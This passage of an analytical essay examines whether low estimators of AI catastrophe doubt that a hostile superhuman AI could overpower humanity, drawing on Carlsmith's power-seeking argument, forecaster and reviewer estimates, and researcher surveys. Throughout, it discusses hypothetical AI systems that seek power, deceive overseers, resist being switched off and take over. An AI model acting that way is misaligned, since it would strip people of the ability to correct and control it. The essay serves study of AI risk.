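# Doubts that superhuman AI could overpower humanity, and low estimates of AI catastrophe

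## What exactly do low estimators doubt?

People who study the long-run risks of artificial intelligence often estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe for humanity this century. Their estimates range from far below 0.1% to more than 50%. Here, a low estimator is someone whose estimate is roughly 1% or less, and a high estimator is someone whose estimate is roughly 10% or more. Some low estimators think, roughly, that very capable AI is impossible or centuries away. Others expect it before 2100, so they must have another reason for their low estimates. One possible reason is that they doubt AI could overpower humanity even if it tried.

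*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study in April and May 2023 in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk debated it for eight weeks. Eleven were "skeptics", whom the researchers recruited for their low estimates. Nine of these were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within about two years. The other eleven participants, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. At the end, the median skeptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Yet both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics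 and 88% among the concerned group.

We can't infer how common this combination of views is from eleven people on each side who were picked because they disagreed. But some people who have thought hard about the question do hold it (the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project). The skeptics gave a median probability of 20.4% to powerful AI arriving but not being widely used, because of cost, coordinated human decisions or some other reason, compared with 4% for the concerned group. So the skeptics had a slightly milder outcome in mind when they forecast "powerful AI by 2100", but this explains only a small part of the hundredfold gap between the groups.

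### The chain behind most arguments

Most arguments for AI catastrophe pass through four links:

1. People build superhuman AI.
2. Some of that AI has goals that conflict with ours.
3. It acts on those goals against human wishes.
4. It wins.

Doubts that superhuman AI could overpower humanity concern the last link in the chain. Published versions divide the chain into more steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) has six premises, and the fifth, the disempowerment premise, is that AI systems seeking power go on to disempower nearly all of humanity.

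To turn the chain into a probability, a forecaster needs conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some other event has happened. Writing the vertical bar for "given that", the chance that a hostile AI defeats us is

P(built) × P(conflict | built) × P(acts | built and conflict) × P(wins | built, conflict and acts).

The last factor is the chance that a superhuman AI would defeat humanity if it already existed and was pursuing something we do not want. A person can think this situation very unlikely and still think we would lose in it.

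A total on its own therefore doesn't show which links someone doubts. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 50% chance that everything before the last link happens, and gives the AI a 0.2% chance of winning if it does. Her total is 0.5 × 0.002, or 0.1%. Ben gives the AI a 40% chance of winning but only a 0.25% chance of getting that far, so his total is also 0.1%. Clara, a high estimator, agrees with Anna about the early links (50%) and with Ben about winning (40%), so her total is 20%, two hundred times theirs. She disagrees with Anna only about whether the AI could win, and with Ben only about whether it would ever come to a fight. A fourth person who put the two chances at 3.5% and 2.8% would also get a total of about 0.1%, but would disagree with Clara about both.

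The difference affects what would change their minds. If they all learned that a superhuman AI was loose and working against its makers, Anna would raise her estimate from 0.1% to 0.2%, while Ben would raise his to 40%. Most surveys ask only for people's total estimates, so they cannot distinguish Anna from Ben.

Forecasters call a question a crux if its answer would change someone's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues use the word more strictly, and weight the change by how likely each answer is. They call an event a "red flag" if it would alarm someone greatly but the person hardly expects it. Ben's hostile AI is a red flag. A real example from the study is two separate events by 2030 in which AI systems kill large and increasing numbers of people. The median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if that happened, but the median skeptic gave it only a 0.2% chance, so it ranked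 low as a crux. The 1.3% could mean that skeptics resemble Anna, since they would stay fairly calm even after lethal AI incidents. But it could also be that low because the deaths need not come from an AI trying to seize power, or because several skeptics expected early disasters to bring on a strong human response.

Low estimators do not always know which link they doubt. In one recorded call, a concerned participant (alias Wesley) asked a skeptic (alias Blake) whether AI far more capable than humans would turn out fine or would not arrive this century. Blake did not discount either scenario, and also doubted that adequate safeguards would come in time. Wesley could not see how those answers led to a forecast of about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake might be reserving most of the probability for outcomes nobody had thought of, and Blake agreed that this was perhaps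 fair. If so, Blake did not reach the forecast by multiplying the probabilities of the links, and it may not contain a separate estimate for "AI wins".

The links are also less separate than the formula suggests. An AI that expects to lose has a reason not to try, so doubts about whether it would win also bear on whether it would act. One skeptic (alias Ash) made nearly this argument with an analogy to predators, which choose carefully when to attack because violence is risky for the attacker. Human countermeasures are even harder to assign to a single link. Regulators might keep a dangerous system off the market, engineers might switch it off after its first misdeed, or armies might eventually defeat it. A low estimator who says "we would respond" could mean any of these, and only the last is clearly a claim about who wins.

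### Never, not yet, not everyone

Someone who clearly doubts the last link may still be making any one of three different claims. The strongest is that AI could never overpower humanity, however capable it became. A weaker claim is that it could not do so before 2100. Another weaker claim is that AI could take control but would not, or could not, kill everyone. Any of the three could explain the same low estimate of the chance of extinction this century.

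"Never" is the rarest of the three among the 2023 skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them by what year, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power relative to us as we had relative to other species in 2023. Three of the eleven answered "never". The researchers took this to mean that those skeptics thought it less than 50% likely ever to happen, which is much weaker than thinking it impossible.

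The skeptics more typically expected that displacement to happen eventually, but their median date for it was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. One skeptic (alias James) said his view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He expected that such an AI would take longer to build, then more time to become misaligned, and then a long time to try to kill everybody. Only the last of these delays concerns AI defeating humanity.

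The forecasts show the same pattern for a wider set of bad outcomes, in which AI causes extinction, halves the population or makes average human life miserable. The medians by period were as follows.

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At some point in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(Medians of separate questions need not add up.) The two groups nearly agree over a thousand years, which is decent evidence that many skeptics see AI as dangerous in the long run. It is weaker evidence about when they think AI could win a fight, because the cluster also includes human misuse and outcomes far short of defeat. Someone who holds the "not yet" view can give a low estimate for this century without expecting the next to be safe.

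"Not everyone" depends on what counts as a catastrophe.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and takeover

Extinction means no humans are left. In the 2023 study, an existential catastrophe was either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". In such a collapse, for at least a million years beginning before 2100, either world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population stays below one million. AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people die.

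If AI systems seized control of every government and army but left two billion people alive in a reasonably productive economy, with no say over anything important ever again, that would be a takeover but not extinction. It would not be an existential catastrophe by the study's definition. It very likely would be one for Carlsmith, who follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. But even he treats the step from permanent disempowerment to existential catastrophe as a separate premise, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) also distinguishes the two.

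These distinctions changed some participants' forecasts. One concerned participant went from 65% to 55% during the study after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans do not soon die out, and put about 10% on such a takeover. That participant had not become more hopeful that humans would win. One skeptic raised a forecast after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if the last humans died much later, then lowered it after working out that output below $1 trillion implied that at least 85% of the population had died.

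Rosenberg and colleagues asked about several outcomes by 2100, and the medians differ a great deal:

| Outcome before 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the deaths of over 60% of people within five years | 1% | 32% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 0.01% | 3% |
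| Humans use AI to cause extinction intentionally | 0.03% | 0.5% |

Skeptics give a probability about eight times higher when asked about AI killing most people instead of causing an existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's probability is less than twice as high. Part of the skeptics' doubt is therefore about whether AI would kill everyone, as opposed to most people. This isn't their main doubt, because the two groups' estimates still differ about thirtyfold on whether AI will kill most of humanity.

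The groups' medians are about 18 times apart for extinction that humans intend, and about 800 times apart for extinction that the AI intends (on the unrounded medians). If the skeptics differed from the concerned group only in thinking that killing everyone is hard, and equally hard in both cases, the two ratios should be about the same. So either the skeptics also doubt that AI would want to cause extinction, or they think human helpers would make a large difference to whether it could succeed, but the medians don't show which.

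None of these rows is a forecast of takeover. The question about AI displacing humans comes closest, but some participants did not regard displacement as bad, and it could happen with human consent. Someone who gave a low estimate for extinction could therefore still give a high estimate for humans losing control.

### Three doubts about winning

Three kinds of reason come up again and again when people doubt that a hostile superhuman AI would win.

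One doubt is whether intelligence alone would be enough to overpower humanity. An AI much better than humans at planning, science and persuasion might still fail to defeat them, because success may also take data, energy and machines. Carlsmith, who is worried about AI, grants that the usual comparison with other species is far from conclusive, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

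Another doubt is about physical and logistical obstacles. Skeptics in the 2023 study expected robotics to lag well behind cognitive ability, and thought an AI would need physical capabilities to gain control over resources. They also stressed how hard it would be to reach people all over the planet, including in places accessible only by air or sea.

The remaining doubt is whether one AI could overcome all the others. Most scenarios in which AI defeats humanity involve one AI that is much smarter than everything else, including other AIs. If progress is gradual, there may instead be many AIs with similar abilities and different interests. An AI that tried to take over might then fail to break into military computers because other AIs have reasons to stop it.

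These doubts do not all support the same claim. The difficulty of reaching remote islands is a reason to think some people would survive, but it is little evidence that they would still be in charge. Slow progress in robotics supports the claim that AI could not take over yet, but only while progress stays slow. A balance among AI systems could prevent takeover altogether, but it would support the claim that AI will never take over only if it lasted indefinitely and kept protecting humans.

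## Do low estimators assign a low probability to takeover succeeding?

Anyone who holds one of these three doubts should give a low probability to the AI winning when asked about that step alone. Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report and 21 superforecasters have estimated the steps separately, and 19 of them are low estimators. Eight of the 19 put the AI's chance of winning, given the earlier steps, at 1% or less. Ten put it at 10% or more, and their totals were low mostly because of other steps.

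### Six premises and a product

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it has a fairly accurate model of what it could do with power over people. It doesn't have to be better than humans at everything, so the argument covers weaker AI than "superhuman" might suggest.

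Each of the six premises has a deadline of 2070, and Carlsmith's probability for each is conditional on all the earlier ones. The last column shows the running product of his probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
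| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with a large impact (say, over $1 trillion of damage in total) | 65% | 14% |
| **5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity** | **40%** | **5.4%** |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Of the four links described earlier, premises 1 and 2 cover building the AI, premise 3 covers conflicting goals, premise 4 covers acting on those goals, and premise 5 covers winning. Premise 6 is mostly a judgement about how bad the result would be.

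Carlsmith gave premise 5 a 40% probability. He reasoned that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from humanity losing control of its future, and he could imagine people containing even quite harmful failures. But if the first four premises had all come true, people would already have failed to prevent a great deal, and he thought the situation would look dire.

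He was unsure of all these numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. He would also have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. By May 2022 he had raised his total to more than 10%, but he published only the new total, so we can't tell whether he had become more worried that a takeover would succeed or had raised his estimate for an earlier premise.

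### Twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked outsiders to review a draft of the report and give their own probability for each premise. Most reviewers answered a questionnaire, including Aschenbrenner (2021) and Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, whose responses are both titled *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, instead wrote the free-form *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* The other reviewers were the philosophers David Thorstad, David Wallace, Christian Tarsney and Ben Levinstein, the AI researchers Neel Nanda and Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster Eli Lifland, a software engineer on an AI research team (Anonymous 1) and an academic computer scientist (Anonymous 2).

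| Reviewer | 1. Feasible | 2. Incentives | 3. Hard to align | 4. Major harm | **5. Disempowerment** | 6. Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | **0.5%** | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous 2 | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | **far below 1%** | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | **30%** | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | **20%** | 50% | 0.5% |
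| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | **75%** | – | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | **90%** | 70% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | **50%** | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | **40%** | 95% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | **64%** | 98% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | **50%** | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | **80%** | 95% | 30% |
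| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | **95%** | 98% | 65% |
| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | – | **–** | – | >77% |

(A dash means that the reviewer gave no separate number. Soares gave 95% to catastrophe following once people deploy misaligned systems, which covers several premises at once. Anonymous 2's first number may have meant "more than 0.99%", and the last may rest on a misreading of the premise.)

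Four of the twelve are low estimators, and they disagree about premise 5. Thorstad and Anonymous 2 thought disempowerment extremely unlikely even after a trillion dollars of damage. Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner gave it 30% and 20%, below Carlsmith's 40% but far too high to explain totals of about half a percent.

The two reviewers with 2% estimates are even clearer cases. Wallace gave disempowerment 75%, nearly twice Carlsmith's figure, but his total was small because he thought APS systems had only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070. Anonymous 1 gave disempowerment 90%, more than Lifland did, but thought misaligned systems would probably never do major harm in the first place.

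Open Philanthropy chose these twelve people, so, as with the 2023 study, the table can't show how common such combinations of views are.

### How much of the gap comes from premise 5?

Because a total is a product, we can split the gap between two people into one factor for each premise. Lifland is a convenient high estimator to compare with, since his six numbers multiply to exactly the total he gave. Going from Garfinkel's numbers to Lifland's, premise by premise, the factors are

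2.17 × 1.13 × 5 × 1.8 × 2.67 × 1.27 ≈ 74.

The fifth factor, for disempowerment, is 0.80/0.30 = 2.67. The largest is for premise 3, where Garfinkel gave 15% and Lifland 75%.

Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so we can calculate each premise's share of the gap by dividing the logarithm of its factor by the logarithm of the whole ratio. For disempowerment, the share is log 2.67 / log 74, or 23%. The table shows these shares for the three low estimators who gave all six numbers.

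| Share of the gap with Lifland | Garfinkel | Aschenbrenner | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 18% | 24% | −1% |
| 2. Incentives | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| 3. Hard to align | 37% | 16% | 47% |
| 4. Major harm | 14% | 8% | 8% |
| **5. Disempowerment** | **23%** | **34%** | **36%** |
| 6. Catastrophe | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| Premises 1 to 4 together | 72% | 50% | 64% |

(Thorstad's share for premise 1 is negative because he thought APS systems more likely than Lifland did. Shares may not add to 100% because of rounding.)

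If the gap were spread evenly over the six premises, each would account for 17%. So disempowerment matters somewhat more than the average premise, but the four premises before it together account for at least half of the gap. Replacing Lifland with Kokotajlo or Levinstein, the other high estimators with a full set of numbers, makes little difference to this. Across all nine pairings, disempowerment accounts for between 15% and 36% of the gap.

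If Garfinkel adopted Lifland's 80% for disempowerment and kept his other numbers, his total would rise from 0.4% to 1.1%. If he instead kept his own 30% and adopted Lifland's first four numbers, it would rise to 8.9%. The same two changes would bring Aschenbrenner's total to 2.1% and 3.9%, so doubt that a takeover would succeed affects his total more than Garfinkel's. Thorstad's total would still be only 0.0035% with Lifland's number for disempowerment.

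Some of the gap comes from premise 1, that people will be able to build the AI at all, which is less relevant to people who agree that very capable AI is coming. Without premise 1, the share from disempowerment becomes 28% for Garfinkel, 45% for Aschenbrenner and 36% for Thorstad. The reviewers' numbers for premise 1 are also the most likely to be out of date, because AI has improved a lot since they wrote.

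Premise 5 may also understate doubts about AI's power. Suppose a misaligned system tries to seize power and people stop it after a billion dollars of damage. That counts against premise 4, even though the AI tried and lost. Carlsmith's reasons for doubting premise 4 included limits on the systems' capabilities. We can get a rough upper bound by attributing all of premise 4 to doubts about whether AI would win. Premises 4 and 5 together then account for less than half of the gap, between 29% and 44% in the nine pairings (with premise 1 back in).

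This analysis takes the reviewers' numbers at face value. Each number is conditional on the premises before it, and it is hard to fully imagine a world in which four alarming things have already happened. A reviewer who doesn't may give premise 5 a probability that would be right for a much safer world. We also can't tell from the shares whether the doubts are independent, since a general tendency to think things will turn out fine could lower the probability of every premise at once.

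### Why the low reviewers doubted premise 5

Aschenbrenner gave the fullest reasons. He thought that "correction will be a lot easier than the report presumes", where correction means noticing that an AI system is seeking power and stopping it. He argued that human society already consists of powerful agents with bad goals, and that competition mostly keeps them under control. His example was China, which he described as having the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, the world's second-largest military and probably an appetite for power. He was quite worried about China, but did not expect it to take over the world.

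He expected a misaligned AI to appear in a world already full of other AI systems, including narrow ones built for cyber defence. It would have trouble hacking its way to power, and it would need a lot of computing power, which governments can cut off by force. He suggested using the US Navy to stop chip shipments and using missiles to destroy data centres. He also found it hard to believe that rival countries would put the same AI, or very similar ones, in charge of all their armed forces.

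These arguments leave open the possibility that an AI could be powerful enough to take over. Aschenbrenner wrote that "we are doomed" if someone in a garage can suddenly build an advanced APS system in a world that otherwise looks like ours. He also thought humanity would be in serious trouble if AI systems seemed harmless for years, gained control of the military and then turned on us together. His 20% estimate depends on his view that these situations are unlikely, so evidence about how suddenly AI improves, or about whether different systems would deceive us in the same way, could change it a lot.

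In comments on Aschenbrenner's review, Carlsmith replied that disempowerment does not require one AI to beat everyone else. Humans compete with each other, yet chimpanzees still have no say in what happens. The outcome depends on whether people and the AI systems they control can keep up with the misaligned ones. He thought chip controls and similar advantages would help only temporarily, if at all. He also expected misalignment to be correlated across systems, because if nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

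Part of Garfinkel's difficulty was that he felt "fairly fuzzy about what kinds of outcomes qualify" as permanent disempowerment. Extinction and imprisonment by an all-AI government clearly qualify, but he was unsure about a world where computer emulations of human minds run nearly everything. He also had trouble picturing how misaligned systems would exert power or how the world would get to that point, and said this made it hard to give a probability. His 30% is therefore weak evidence about who would win a particular conflict.

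Thorstad was least convinced by an earlier part of the report, on instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would nearly all seek power because power is useful for most goals. He has since focused his criticism on this idea. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity needs a strong version of it, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Premise 3 also accounted for the largest part of the gap between Lifland's estimates and those in Thorstad's review, from around 2021 or 2022.

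### Twenty-one superforecasters

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, to have superforecasters review the same report. The 21 participants, ten of whom had expertise in AI, first answered the questions alone in September 2022. They then discussed them with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could update their answers a final time in May 2023.

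| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Median, AI expertise (10) | Median, no AI expertise (11) | Lowest to highest | Median after discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 75% | 60% | 5% to 92% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 82% | 20% to 100% | 90% |
| 3. Hard to align | 40% | 65% | 40% | 5% to 100% | 58% |
| 4. Major harm | 65% | 14% | 40% | 0.001% to 100% | 25% |
| **5. Disempowerment** | **40%** | **14%** | **10%** | **0% to 70%** | **5%** |
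| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 20% | 95% | 0.1% to 100% | 40% |
| Total | 5% | 0.15% | about 0.3% | 0% to 15% | 1% |

(One forecaster gave no number for premise 3, and another gave a total of "20% or around 0%", which the range leaves out.)

People with expertise in AI gave similar estimates to the others for premise 5, but much lower estimates for premises 4 and 6. The groups were so small, though, that a few people could greatly change a median.

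Fifteen of the 21 gave totals of 1% or less when working alone. Of these, six put disempowerment at 1% or less, one at 4% and eight between 10% and 50%. Their median for disempowerment was 10%, compared with 20% for the five who gave totals of 5% or more, which is a small difference given how far apart the two groups' totals were.

Two of the fifteen show how different low estimators can be. One, without AI expertise, gave estimates that implied a 7% chance of the first four premises all coming true, but put the chance of disempowerment at only 1% if they did, for a total of 0.1%. Another, with AI expertise, put the chance of disempowerment at 50% if the first four premises came true, but gave that less than a 0.1% chance of happening, for a total of 0.04%.

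After discussion, however, the superforecasters' medians for the first four premises multiply to about a 10% chance of misaligned AI doing a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 14%. The large difference is on premise 5, where their median was 5% and Carlsmith gave 40%. By the same logarithmic measure, premise 5 accounts for 65% of the gap between the products of all six premises, premise 6 for 27% and the first four for 8%.

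This is the best evidence in either exercise that doubts about AI winning are central to low estimates. But the medians together may not match any one forecaster's view. Some forecasters put premise 4 near zero, far from the median, and for some of them it accounts for most of their doubt. The six medians also multiply to only 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% total that the group gave, which illustrates the trouble with multiplying many steps. I would rely more on the individual answers to see where forecasters differ, and more on the medians to see what the group as a whole found hard to believe.

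### The 2070 deadline

The deadline also makes a low probability for premise 5 ambiguous between "not yet" and "never". Suppose a forecaster expects the first APS systems in 2060. Misaligned systems would then have ten years to do a trillion dollars of damage and go on to disempower nearly everyone. The forecaster could reasonably give premise 5 a probability of 5% and still expect AI to win by 2100. Carlsmith noted that a later deadline would raise his own estimates.

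The superforecasters answered one question with a longer horizon. Assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all human cognitive work, exists by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity would go extinct, or lose most of its future potential, because it had lost control of AGI. They also gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, so their answers imply a 2.4% chance of catastrophe from AGI built by then. That is more than twice the 1% they gave to catastrophe by 2070 from the six premises. Some of the increase probably comes from the extra 130 years. Some may come from the wording, since the question about 2200 does not require all six premises to hold, and AGI may be a more demanding standard than an APS system.

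## What do surveys and interviews of AI researchers show?

Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters estimated each step of his argument separately, but there were only 33 of them. Surveys of AI researchers have reached thousands of people. In the largest surveys, respondents estimate how likely a catastrophe is, but not how likely a hostile AI would be to overpower humanity. When researchers explain in their own words why they are not very worried, they talk mostly about earlier steps of the argument. Some doubt that anyone will build such an AI, some doubt that it would have goals of its own, and some expect engineers to correct it in time.

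### Surveys that ask for a total

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, runs the largest of these surveys. Its *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports answers from 738 machine learning researchers. Several questions were about what would follow high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of that point, and an 80% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically. The median respondent also gave roughly even odds that an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI makes AI research faster and faster, was broadly correct.

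A typical respondent therefore expected AI to go far beyond human ability. But being better than people at every profession isn't the same as being able to defeat them, and we can't tell from these answers whether respondents thought the first would lead to the second.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 and got answers from 2,778 researchers. Half of them gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

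These numbers are all totals, so a low one could come from a researcher who doubts that AI would win a fight with humanity or from one who doubts that there would be a fight. The outcome could also happen without AI defeating anyone, because humans could use AI to wipe out or permanently disempower other humans.

Depending on how AI Impacts worded the question, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that people would eventually build high-level machine intelligence. This can drive away the people who most doubt the assumption, though it isn't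 a flaw in itself. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly six in seven did not answer.

Researchers give a very different impression when they can name their own concerns, as they apparently could in the survey behind Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. More than 3% were worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. These results are compatible with AI Impacts' results. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction can still mention misinformation first because it is already a problem. Someone else might mention misinformation without having considered whether AI could overpower humanity.

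### Reasons in researchers' own words

Interviews can show the reasons behind researchers' risk estimates. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Gates presented standard arguments that AI poses an existential risk and asked what the researchers thought. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) later used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of these interviews, and turned the top nine into statements for a new survey.

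Judging by those statements, common objections were that AGI is too far away to worry about, that current methods won't produce it, that AI systems will remain tools without goals, that we can always turn them off, that the risks are overstated, and that safety work slows progress. Only the objection that we can turn AI off has much to do with whether AI could overpower humanity.

Gates held the interviews before ChatGPT came out, and some of the objections have probably lost support since. Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts' respondents moved their date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047. A researcher who told Gates that AGI was too far away might not say so now, but that doesn't mean they would now expect a hostile AI to win.

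People who know the arguments well tend to give more developed reasons. Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, describes conversations with Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson, whom AI Impacts chose because they were relatively optimistic that people would develop advanced AI safely. Four of the conversations had three themes in common:

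- The researchers found the traditional arguments for AI risk unconvincing, and thought sudden jumps in AI's abilities unlikely.
- They expected safety problems to be easier to solve later, when people would know more about powerful AI.
- They expected ordinary machine learning researchers to work on the problems as the evidence for them grew.

In his interview, written up as *Rohin Shah*, Shah gave a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. The remaining 10% may be too high to count as a low estimate of catastrophe, although AI could be unsafe without causing one. He expected AI to develop fairly gradually, and researchers to correct safety problems as they came up. He also thought more powerful systems would be easier to understand, because they would use features of the world that humans use too.

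This is close to Aschenbrenner's view that correction will be easier than Carlsmith presumed. It is a reason to think that people will not face a hostile superhuman AI, but it would offer little reassurance if they did. The argument also depends on gradual progress, because a system far more capable than the last might have dangerous problems that nobody had seen in weaker systems.

Field's survey gives mixed evidence about whether ordinary AI researchers would work on these problems. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, so many of them would have needed to learn more first.

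### Can we just turn it off?

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and 111 responded. Field defined AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field identified two views from ratings that tended to go together. One sees AI as a "controllable tool" and the other sees it as an "uncontrollable agent".

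| Statement (shortened) | View | Agree | Average, safety researchers | Average, academics | Average, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | Tool | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| **We can always turn off AIs that behave badly** | **Tool** | **35%** | **1.29** | **2.93** | **2.71** |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | Tool | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
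| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | Agent | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | Agent | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | – | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | – | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | – | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
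| Safety work often slows progress | – | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The two views are clusters of beliefs, and the respondents do not divide neatly into two camps. Since 43% said catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% said researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% said both. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. With a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. A single general attitude to AI could also explain the links.

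Safety researchers and academics differed by only about 0.4 points on whether AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, but by 1.6 points on whether we could always turn it off and 1.7 points on whether the risks are overstated. This may suggest that people disagree more about AI's power than about its motives, but the published percentages and averages imply that there were only seven or eight safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship where Field was doing the survey.

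It is also unclear what people meant when they agreed that we can always turn AI off. They might have thought that an AI would try to stop us and fail, or that it would not try because it is only a tool. People who agreed with this statement also tended to agree that AI will have no goals of its own, which fits the second reading. The word "always" is another problem, because someone who expects humans to win a long and damaging struggle with AI should disagree with the statement despite doubting that AI could overpower us.

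Field also asked respondents for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, and published ten of the answers. Two doubted that current methods would lead to AGI. Others objected to the idea that AI would turn on people, or thought corporations or slow damage to society were the real danger. None said that a hostile AI would lose. One called it a misconception that AIs "can be turned off if they behave badly".

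Respondents who were more familiar with safety research were somewhat less skeptical. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among respondents who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that the risks are overstated. Field suggests that some people may be skeptical because they don't know the research. But the worry may have come first, since worried people have more reason to read the research.

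Field tested more directly whether reading changes opinions, by giving each respondent one of four short texts. One was by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI, and another was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. A short text may be too little to change anyone's mind, but the skeptics in the 2023 study debated the subject for weeks and still gave very low estimates, so lack of familiarity can't be the main explanation for their doubts.

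### Chains of reasoning on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for reasons in conversations that weren't set up as research on AI risk. They used language models to analyse 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, from 2018 to April 2025, on which guests typically talk for two or three hours. The guests include people with very low and very high estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe. Field cites an estimate below 1% from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and one of 99% from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety.

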